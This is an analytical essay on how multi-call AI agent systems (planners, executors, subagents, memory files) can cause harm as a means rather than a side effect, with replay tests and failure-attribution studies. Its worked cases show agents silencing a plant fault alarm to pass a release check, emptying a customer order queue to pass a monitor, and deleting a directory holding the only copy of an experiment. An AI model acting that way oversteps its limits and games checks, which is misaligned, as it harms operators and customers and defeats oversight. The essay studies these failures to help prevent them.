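# Harm as a Means in AI Agent Systems: Scaffolds, Memory and Subagents

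## What is an agent system, and when is a harm a means?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, until the task is complete. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, describe the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a goal in words, generates a plan, acts through software tools, observes the results and plans again. This usually involves many separate runs of a model, joined by ordinary code, along with files of notes and sometimes further agents that do part of the job, even though it looks from outside like the work of one thing. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, call this arrangement a compound AI system and write it as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models,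 C the set of other components, and D the design that connects them. An agent system is a compound AI system that carries out tasks. Its design is important because it determines which facts reach which model.

People who do harm during a task can often tell us whether the harm served the task or was a side effect. This is harder to determine for an agent system, because the goal may appear in the output of one model run, the fact that makes the harm useful in the output of another, and the harmful command somewhere else.

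### One task through an agent system

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of its industrial plant's software. A release gate, a program that runs a list of checks, blocks the release until every check passes. One check fails while a signal named S-12 is high. A user asks an agent system to get the new version released. The case is fictional, but the kinds of systems in it are ordinary.

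The smallest unit of an agent system is the model call, which is one run of a language model on one input, giving one output. A call by itself changes nothing in the outside world. The code around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, builds the input, acts on the output and determines what happens next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command that prints a file. For a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user, possibly after hundreds of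 tool calls.

Codex's requests are stateless, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation every time, including some of the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. The model therefore reads the growing text afresh at each request, although the agent appears to have one continuous train of thought. Every model has a context window, a maximum length for input and output together, so once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a design that keeps the full log of events outside the context window, partly because it is hard to predict which details later steps will need. A complete record can therefore exist on disk while the model call that takes an action works from a summary.

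Tool calls carry just as little information. In the same Anthropic design, the scaffold sends a tool's name and an input and gets back a string of text, and nothing in that exchange shows whether the tool is a software container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. A command that sets S-12 low could return "ok" without showing what depends on S-12.

Many systems use one call, the planner, to write the steps and other calls, the executor, to carry them out. In the loosest arrangement tested in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), the executor receives the plan as part of its input and then proceeds one step at a time, with nothing in the code to hold it to the plan. Stricter scaffolds build the plan's structure into the code that runs the steps. Either way, the executor gets only what the plan's wording contains. In the release example, the planner's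 input holds the user's request and little else, and one line of its plan, "make the gate's checks pass", mentions no signal or alarm.

The executor now has a step to complete and no information on why the gate is shut, so it starts a subagent, an agent that does part of another agent's task. According to the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, a subagent begins without the parent's conversation, so its prompt must contain whatever it needs from the parent. (An exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far.) The subagent may open dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the parent. Subagents can start subagents of their own, so one request can grow into a tree of agents, with the same limits on what passes between them at every branch. In the release example, the subagent's final message is that check 7 fails while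 S-12 is high, which is true and answers the question. The executor then sets S-12 low, check 7 passes, the gate opens and the release goes out.

S-12 is the plant's fault alarm. When the signal is low, the alarm is silent and a real fault can continue unnoticed. Only a stored document records what S-12 does, and no call had that document in its input.

Such an omission can happen in ordinary use. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and its context ends with it. Persistent memory consists of notes and files that survive the session and that later sessions read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code carries knowledge across sessions through instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes. Instruction files in the working folder and the folders above it load at the start, while one in a subfolder loads only after the agent works with a file in that subfolder. Claude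 Code also removes block comments from these files, which maintainers can use to leave notes for one another, before the text reaches the model. A line explaining S-12 could therefore stay in the project for years, visible to every engineer, and never enter a model call. Even a line that does load is only context, so it can't guarantee that an action is blocked. To block an action whatever the model outputs, a developer needs something that the scaffold enforces, such as a deny rule in the settings or a hook, which is a piece of code that runs before the tool does.

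Some experimental evidence suggests that agents are less likely to reach the right answer when the facts are split among them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as in hiring or investment, and then voted. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while facts held by only one agent favoured the better one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%, over 400 episodes per model. Those agents could at least talk to each other, and each decisive fact was in one agent's context, whereas in the release example no agent had the decisive fact in its context. The post also points out that agents differ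 only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model, so a planner and an executor that run on the same model may differ in little besides their inputs.

### Means and side effects

A means is an outcome that an agent brings about because it helps to reach a goal. A side effect is an outcome the agent causes that played no part in why the agent acted. In everyday speech, people mark the difference with "in order to". For example, a cook chops onions in order to make soup. The chopping also makes the cook weep, but the weeping is a side effect because the cook didn't chop the onions in order to weep.

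The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a well-known version of the contrast in 1987, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the enemy's population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. Both foresee the children's deaths, and Strategic Bomber has worried about them a good deal. The deaths are a means only for Terror Bomber, and Bratman finds the difference in how each pilot thinks and behaves. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including what time to attack and what type of bomb to use. He will reject an otherwise useful troop movement if it would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. If he learns in mid-air that they have moved to another school, he will try to follow them there. Strategic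 Bomber has no reason to do any of this.

An outcome can be a means even if the person who brings it about dislikes it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English case of 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. A person can also be guilty of a harm that is only a side effect. Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance gains nothing from the passengers' deaths, but knows that the deaths are virtually certain if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and English courts have in some cases accepted it as enough for murder. Ashton expects algorithms to do criminal kinds of harm more often as side effects than as aims.

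Moral philosophers have built a doctrine on this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Plausible versions add that the good must be in proportion to the harm and that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. Di Nucci rejects the doctrine's account of the two pilots. He argues that if both believe either target would weaken the enemy, Terror Bomber's fault is simply that he picked the children when he could have picked an equally effective target that raised no moral objection. That may be right, but Bratman's observations about the pilots' behaviour still hold, as Di Nucci allows, and the behaviour matters most to anyone trying to prevent harm.

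A harm that is a means recurs wherever it is useful, because an agent that is blocked from causing it one way, but still has the same goal, has a reason to look for another. A side effect recurs with the action that produces it, and a slightly different action will often avoid it while still achieving the goal. Some side effects can't be avoided this way, since no ordinary bomb can destroy a munitions plant and spare a school that shares a wall with it. An agent may also drop a harmful means once an easier, harmless one is available. Still, an engineer can usually remove a side effect by changing a procedure, whereas removing a means takes away part of how the system was getting its job done.

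### Was silencing the alarm a means?

In a variant of the release example, no check reads S-12. The gate stays shut until the server runs a certain update, installing the update requires a restart, and the restart happens to set S-12 low. The alarm still falls silent and the same fault goes unnoticed, but the release doesn't depend on the silence. If an engineer found a way to install the update without a restart, or switched the alarm back on a minute later, the release would still go ahead.

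In the original case, switching the alarm back on before the release shuts the gate again. If the company moved the alarm to another signal, S-15, and pointed check 7 at that, the same plan and the same sort of report would probably lead the executor to set S-15 low. The executor would silence whichever signal the gate checks, much as Terror Bomber would follow the children if they moved. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws this line between intended effects and side effects in a formal definition.

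The case is not fully like Terror Bomber, though, because Terror Bomber knows that the children are children. The executor's input contained the name S-12 and a check that failed while S-12 was high, and under that description setting the signal low was plainly a means. "Silencing the plant's fault alarm" describes the same event, but that description was not available to any call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an older version of this difficulty, the problem of closeness, and reports no clear resolution. Some harms are so close to what the agent was trying to do that it is hard to say whether they are side effects of the means or part of it. Here, one can argue that the gate required only a low reading and that the operators' ignorance of a fault contributed nothing, or reply that in this plant a low reading and a silent alarm are a single event.

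The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives a version of a case from Elizabeth Anscombe that shows how much knowledge matters to whether someone acts intentionally. A man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. On this account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he neither wants nor intends the harm. In the release example, the corresponding fact was in a document inside the system, and it is far from obvious whether that counts as the system having known it.

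If silencing the alarm was a means, it could have been a means for the executor call, the agent system, the people who built the system, or no one. The executor call set S-12 low to get check 7 to pass, though nothing in its input connected S-12 with an alarm. The agent system is a candidate because the planner's line supplied a goal, the subagent's message supplied the obstacle, and the executor's command removed it, which together resemble a plan. On that view the silence was a system-level means, an outcome that is a means for the agent system as a whole though no single call planned it as one. Or the intention may belong, if to anyone, to the people who built the system, wrote check 7 and gave an agent write access to a plant signal. Ashton notes that an owner who intends an algorithm to commit what would be a crime is as guilty as anyone who uses a tool for one, but that without such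 an intention the owner's guilt is much less clear. Finally, the silence may have been no one's means, and may have resulted from a series of steps that were each reasonable on the information available. There might then be what Ashton calls a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is criminally responsible.

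## How can we test whether a harm was a means for the whole system?

We can test whether someone acted in order to get a result by asking what they would have done if the result had been certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses this idea to define intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She wouldn't water them if they were going to grow regardless, so she waters them in order to make them grow. In another, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though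 he knew it would happen.

The definition counts means as intended, along with final aims. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. If someone guaranteed any one of these outcomes, the robot could skip that step, so by this definition it intends all three.

Some actions rest on several reasons. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, makes her look good and lowers her tax bill, and none of these reasons alone would make her give. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes together to make the other action as good, provided that no smaller set would do. Without that condition, the charity's newsletter, which Alice also gets and doesn't care about, would count as one of her reasons. Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the circumstances. If S-12 happened to be low already on the night of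 the release, the command to set it low would change nothing, and the silence that night would not count as intended.

### Beliefs and behaviour

The paper gives the definition in a subjective and a behavioural version. Both use a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision, and in the subjective version another is its utility, a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. A policy is a rule that takes what the agent observes and gives what it does. Call the agent's actual policy π, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. The agent intended a set of outcomes Y if

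expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held at the values π would have given it,

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. In the subjective version, the diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

The behavioural version doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or utility. An observer fixes the outcome in the real environment, in a way the agent can respond to, and checks whether the agent's policy changes. The paper applies this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still carried on to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course. The paper also reports a test in which GPT-4 was instructed to make a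 user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

The two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under every such change to its environment. It must also prefer π to π′ only when π is strictly better. The second condition deals with ties. If the alarm will be silent anyway, setting S-12 low and leaving it alone are equally good, and a system that kept setting it low out of habit would show no change in behaviour.

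Language models meet the first condition only roughly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models use the abilities they have. A model scores 0 if it does no better than random choices and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, with results in between scored in proportion. For example, if stacking blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, and a model could build one of 17 cm but builds one of 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 cm and scores 0.75. Most of the models fell short of 1 on simple tasks with at most five blocks, often because they took too few measurements. These models were available in spring 2025, and current ones may well score higher. But any model that doesn't fully use its abilities may keep doing something useless, or fail to do something useful, for reasons unrelated to its goal.

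### The release example in numbers

Let utility be 1 if the release goes out and 0 otherwise. In the original case, the action is to set S-12 low. In the restart variant, no check reads S-12, but the gate needs an update that requires a restart. The action in that variant is to install the update.

| | Act | Leave things alone | Leave things alone, alarm silent anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 | 0 | 1 |
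| Restart variant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the original case, guaranteeing the silence raises the score for doing nothing from 0 to 1, which equals the score for acting. The inequality then holds (1 ≤ 1), but it fails if nothing is guaranteed (1 ≤ 0), so the silence alone is the smallest set that works and is therefore a means. In the restart variant, guaranteeing the silence still leaves the update missing, so doing nothing still scores 0 and the silence is a side effect. Guaranteeing both the update and the silence would raise the score to 1, but the update does that by itself, so the condition on smaller sets excludes the silence.

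The 1 at the end of the first row depends on treating "S-12 is low" and "the alarm is silent" as one event. If the plant had a separate horn that sounded whenever S-12 was high, cutting the horn's wire would guarantee silence. S-12 would stay high, the gate would stay shut, and doing nothing would score 0. In that model, the low signal is the means and the silence is a side effect of it. This fits a general result the paper proves, because an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and no such chain runs through the horn.

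This is the problem of closeness again. The definition doesn't solve it, but turns it into a choice of variables, which engineers can at least discuss. In the release example, S-12 is itself the alarm, so a single variable seems right. With a separate horn, two variables would be better. The difference is useful in practice because engineers could connect the horn to a signal that the gate doesn't read, and the release would then go out with the alarm still working.

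### From one call to the whole system

If we give the executor call a utility of 1 when check 7 passes, the same calculation shows that it intended the low signal. But a causal model built from the call's input would not include an alarm, so on the subjective version the call can't have intended to silence one.

The paper makes the same point with a human example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis has caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend it, because as he sees it the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people. The executor is like Louis in that one event had two descriptions and only one was available to the agent. But Louis hit the pedestrian by accident, whereas the executor's output was a command to set S-12 low. Louis also wanted his uncle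 dead, while the executor's input contained no reason for or against a silent alarm.

The other calls seem even less likely to be the source of a plan to silence the alarm. If S-12 had been low from the start, the planner would have written the same plan, because its input contained little more than the user's request. The subagent's message would have changed, reporting that check 7 passes instead of fails, and a naive use of the behavioural version would count this as intention. By that standard, a thermometer would also have intentions, because its reading changes with the temperature. The paper acknowledges that the behavioural version can ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and says that the ascription is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

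We can treat everything between the user's request and the commands that reach the plant as one decision. The policy is then the whole process that turns a request and the plant's state into commands, and the utility is 1 for a release. The table above applies unchanged, and the silence is a means for the system even though no call intended it.

That result depends on assumptions that we can't get from the definition. The paper covers a single decision and leaves cases with several decisions to later work. A single decision can be the choice of a policy that runs over many steps, so we can treat the calls as one decision. But this assumes that they form one decision-maker, which is part of what we want to find out. If we keep the calls separate, "another action" becomes unclear, because we have to specify whether the other calls behave as before when the executor leaves S-12 alone. For example,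 a scaffold that retries failed steps might produce the same command a minute later.

The system also has no given utility function. The user asked for a release, the planner wrote "make the gate's checks pass", and the company presumably wanted a release from a plant with a working alarm. Each goal implies a different utility function, and if the company's goal counts as the system's own, the system did badly at it. The system's beliefs are just as hard to determine. If they include everything in its storage, it knew that the signal it set low was an alarm, but if they include only what reached a call, it didn't. The subjective version needs one causal model, and here there are at least two candidates and no mathematical basis for choosing between them.

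### Finding the agent by experiment

The behavioural version takes its idea of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

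Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and because the floor is icy, the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, it starts to choose left. Changing how slippery the ice is can also change its choice. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse values its position only as a way to get cheese. The same experiment would work for S-12. The experimenter would cut the link between the signal and the gate, then check whether the system still puts effort into the signal.

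Kenton and colleagues also show that analyzing one part of a system can miss what the whole is doing. In actor-critic learning, a common design for training AI systems, a critic predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. A researcher who models only the critic as an agent, with the aim of predicting accurately, will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, when in any ordinary sense it is trying to influence both. The researcher can correct this mistake by using a coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent. An actor-critic system is much simpler than a planner with an executor and subagents, but it is a clear precedent for a means that appears only at the level of the whole system.

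The method has a weakness in deciding what counts as one agent, which is what we most need it for in an agent system. What counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes, and Kenton and colleagues say that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. The method also merges agents that share a utility, so in one of their examples it treats a human and a robot assistant with the same goal as a single agent. It would also merge a planner and an executor that both work towards the release, which seems right, but it would include the user who asked for the release in that same agent.

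They also discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. On their account, the thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself, but the thermostat and its design process together are. An agent system can adapt to a change if one of its calls reads about it, but otherwise it won't adapt any more than the thermostat does.

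In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They ask whether a mouse that heads for some cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only later. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model chosen by the researcher fits a system. They add that the calculations become intractable once two agents respond to each other.

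The objection about calculation matters less for a test that only counts what a system does, since nobody has to work out the best strategy for each call. The objection about the choice of goal is harder to avoid. An experiment can separate any two goals, but only if someone has thought of both. For example, an engineer could open the gate by hand while check 7 still fails. The system's behaviour follows the check if it still sets S-12 low, and follows the release if it simply sends the release out.

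### The replay test

A replay test runs a system again with one fact changed so that the harm is no longer useful, to see whether the system still causes it. For the release example, the engineers would build a simulated plant and run the same model and scaffold in it, with the same request, files and memory as in the original run.

They would start by running the unchanged system many times, because a language model's outputs vary from run to run and the original incident may have been a fluke. If only two runs in fifty set S-12 low, there is little behaviour to explain, and they would need many more runs to see it change.

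Next, the engineers would change one fact so that silencing the alarm no longer helps. They could make check 7 depend on a harmless maintenance lamp instead of S-12, so that it fails while the lamp is on, and leave S-12 as the alarm. If the silence was a means, the system should now turn off the lamp and leave the alarm alone. Holding S-12 low from the start would be the simplest way to follow the definition, but every check would then pass. With nothing to do, the system would leave S-12 alone whatever its reasons had been. The restart variant needs no such change, because no check reads S-12 there and the alarm still falls silent.

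The changed fact should reach the system by the usual route, in this case through the file that defines check 7, which the subagent reads. Adding a sentence to a prompt is easier but can mislead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a case in which GPT-4 translates French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. The paper offers two other explanations, and in both the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. It may have revealed what the text was about, as if someone had told Louis who the pedestrian was, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

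If the engineers must change the wording, they need a control. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a useful one. The experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added one of three sentences. One supported the model's preferred action, one supported the runner-up, and the third, the control, had a similar form but named no action. The control shows how much of any change comes from the interruption itself. The added sentences also had less effect later in the reasoning and when the model already leaned strongly towards one action. A replay that starts halfway through a run could therefore miss a dependence that a replay from the beginning would have shown.

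Finally, the engineers run the changed version many times and compare how often S-12 goes low. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, which used the open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent needed a key and picked it up in 100% of runs. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of about a hundred runs. The fall from 100% to 17% is strong evidence that the key was mostly a means. But a single run without the door would have had about a one in six chance of suggesting that the key was not a means. Three such runs would all mislead only about once in 200 times.

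The remaining 17% also needs explaining. In the version without a door, 75% of the agent's wrong moves were towards the key, so the key seems to have attracted the agent even when it had no use. An agent system might likewise set a signal low because the files mention it often or because similar fixes are common in its training data. A harm that persists at a low rate after it is no longer useful may need a different remedy from one that stops completely.

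A harm can persist at the full rate even if it was a means. Suppose two of the gate's checks read S-12 and the engineers change only one. The silence is still useful and the system still causes it, so the engineers could wrongly conclude from the replay that the harm is a side effect. They would have to change both checks together. They could also mistake a side effect for a means if the changed system leaves S-12 alone only because it got stuck before reaching that step. Counting how many runs complete the task in each version helps catch this error. Arghal and colleagues did this and found that their agent reached the goal in 100% of runs with the door and 98.9% without it.

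The same procedure works on a single call. The engineers keep the planner's line and the subagent's message unchanged, vary only what the executor receives, and run that call repeatedly. If the executor's command changes with its input, while the planner's output stays the same across all versions of the whole run, they have learned where in the system the dependence is. They can also add a line to the executor's input explaining what S-12 does. If the commands then stop, the missing fact mattered, but if they continue, it is harder to attribute the silence to ignorance.

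A positive result means the system's behaviour depends on the harm being useful. Philosophers disagree about whether this dependence amounts to having an intention.

### What logs can show

Replaying an incident requires a copy of the environment, but investigators may have only a log. Researchers in the growing field of failure attribution try to identify, from the log alone, which agent and which step caused a task to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Its definition of a decisive error is also counterfactual: the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best automated methods identified the right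 agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

Newer models and methods do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn the log into a graph of what each part of the run took from earlier parts, and a second agent to trace the error back through the graph. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2% for the benchmark's automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. For the benchmark's one hand-built system, which has much longer logs, the figures were 63.8% and 29.3%. The graph matters here as much as the scores, because a harm that is a means for the whole system leaves a trace in what later parts take from earlier ones,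 as when a line in the plan is carried into a subagent's message and then into a command.

Mistakes are still hard to locate in long, realistic runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The best results were 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. A small model they trained for the task did better than all six.

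Even good scores need checking, because a simple rule can score well on some benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On other data, several published methods clearly outperform such rules. They also used a form of replay to look for the step that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable.

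One response is to plant the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted single errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so every failure has a known cause. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of this set, the agent's reasoning stops after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

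The task succeeded in the release example, which is a simpler reason why most of these methods would miss it. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Setting S-12 low led directly to the release, and arguably nothing in the executor's input made that setting wrong.

They do describe a real run with the same structure. An agent building a project ran out of disk space, so it cleared the largest directory it found and finished the job. The run counted as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The counterfactual definition distinguishes means from side effect more clearly here than in the silent alarm case. Clearing the directory was a means, because the agent would have had no reason to do it with enough free space. Losing the experiment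 was a side effect, because clearing the directory would have freed just as much space if a backup had existed elsewhere. Replaying the run once with a bigger disk and once with a backup could test both claims.

A log is most useful for finding out which facts reached which call, which takes no judgement about mistakes. If the scaffold saved every input, the engineers can search the inputs for the document that explains S-12. In the release example they would find it in none of them, so no call read the document and went ahead regardless. The engineers can also see in the log that the subagent's message linked S-12 to check 7, which is the fact to change in a replay.

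## How can a planner and an executor produce a harmful means that neither planned?

An online shop runs a nightly check that fails if any order has waited in the queue for more than an hour. One night a fault stops the program that processes orders, so the queue grows and the check fails. An employee asks an agent system to get the check to pass. The proper solution is to fix the program and let it work through the backlog. Deleting the queued orders would also make the check pass, but then nobody would ship them.

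Removing unprocessed orders from the queue is the harm, and it also makes the check pass. The permanent loss of the orders is a side effect, like the lost experiment in the disk-space case, because a backup would prevent it and the check would still pass.

### A step without its purpose

The planner writes its plan before the system has inspected the shop's server, so it can't name the obstacle. It writes "clear what blocks the check", which specifies a result but not a method. The executor reads this line and the output of the check, which lists 4,112 items in a queue called main_q2, all more than an hour old. The executor empties the queue with one command, and the check passes.

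As in the release example, the goal came from the plan and the obstacle came from the system being repaired. In this case, the obstacle's name did not indicate that it involved orders.

When a step is this abstract, the harm also shifts when the obstacle changes. If the plant's alarm moved to another signal, for example, the harm would move with it. A specific step such as "restart the order processor" wouldn't apply to a new obstacle. So the vaguer the plan, the more the whole system behaves as if it were looking for things to remove, even though the planner's plan doesn't name any.

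Developers often deliberately separate purpose from execution. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a system from the coding-tool company Cursor in which planners leave the coding to workers, who don't plan. A lone agent has to track both the overall goal and the current task, which helps explain why agents drift on long jobs. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the workers keep at their assigned task until it is done, without considering the wider project. The arrangement suits very large jobs. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of Cursor's agents writing over a million lines of code for a single project. These accounts show that executors with a narrow view are a normal product of good engineering, though none of them reports harm like that in the shop.

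One remedy is for the planner to send the purpose with the step, for example "get the check to pass, so that customers receive their orders on time". The executor would then have a reason to find out what main_q2 contains. But the planner would have to guess which purposes will matter before it knows what the obstacle is, and listing every purpose the shop has would make the plan very long.

### An executor that leaves the plan

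Suppose instead that the planner's input includes information about the queue, and the planner writes a safe plan: find the fault in the order processor, fix it, let the processor work through the backlog, and run the check again. Following this plan would protect the orders, even though protecting them isn't one of its steps. The executor tries several times to fix the fault and fails. By then its input is mostly error messages and reports that the check still fails, and it looks for another way to pass the check. It is still pursuing the plan's goal but has abandoned the steps that made the goal safe to pursue, so an investigator who read only the plan would find nothing wrong.

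In a September 2026 study, Oota and colleagues measured how often executors leave their plans. They tested three open models on four sets of tasks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two kinds of web browsing (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The model first wrote a plan, and an executor running on the same model then worked with that plan in its input. A program matched the plan's steps to the executor's actions and counted a run as keeping the plan only if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. The table gives the share of runs that kept the plan, averaged over three repetitions.

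| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

Executors kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more.

These percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34), so it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. The study also measured the order of steps, not harm, so an executor that did two harmless steps in the wrong order counts as having left the plan.

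When executors depart from a plan, what they do instead seems to depend a good deal on their training. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight versions of a plan for fixing bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Without any plan, two of the models still followed most of these steps. When the researchers moved the patch ahead of the test, one model, Devstral-small, still wrote the test first. An executor can therefore take a step that neither its plan nor its user suggested, simply because the step is common. For example, emptying a stuck queue is standard advice for printers, and an executor might do the same to a queue of orders.

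Leaving the plan can also be the right choice. Without a plan, each model in Liu and colleagues' study fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, although much of this was chance variation between runs. In the cases that chance did not explain, the plan had often led the model to write a faulty test and then repeatedly fail it. Overall, though, the models did better with the standard plan than without one, and better still when the scaffold repeated the plan every five steps.

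A scaffold can also enforce the plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of tasks when the plan was only part of its input, and 84% when the scaffold broke the task into subgoals and issued them one at a time. Its best result was 92%, with a scaffold that wrote several plans, carried out each one and had a judge pick the best outcome. Enforcement would help the shop only if the plan were safe, since a strict scaffold would also carry out "clear what blocks the check."

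### A loop that keeps whatever passes

Picking among outcomes can make a rare mistake common. Suppose the shop's scaffold copies the server, lets the executor attempt one repair on the copy and runs the check there. If the check fails, the scaffold discards the copy and starts again with the same input, up to a limit of 100 attempts. If the check passes, the scaffold makes the same changes to the live server and stops.

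The fault is hard to fix, so each attempt has a 1% chance of an honest repair. It also has a 2% chance of emptying the queue. Either one makes the check pass, so an attempt passes 3% of the time. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%, so the loop gets a pass in about 95% of runs. Emptying the queue is twice as likely as an honest repair, so two thirds of those passes drop the orders. The system therefore does harm in about 63% of runs, although a single attempt does so only 2% of the time. In general, if *h* is the chance of an honest repair, *b* the chance of emptying the queue and *n* the number of attempts allowed, then

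chance of harm = *b* / (*h* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *h* − *b*)ⁿ].

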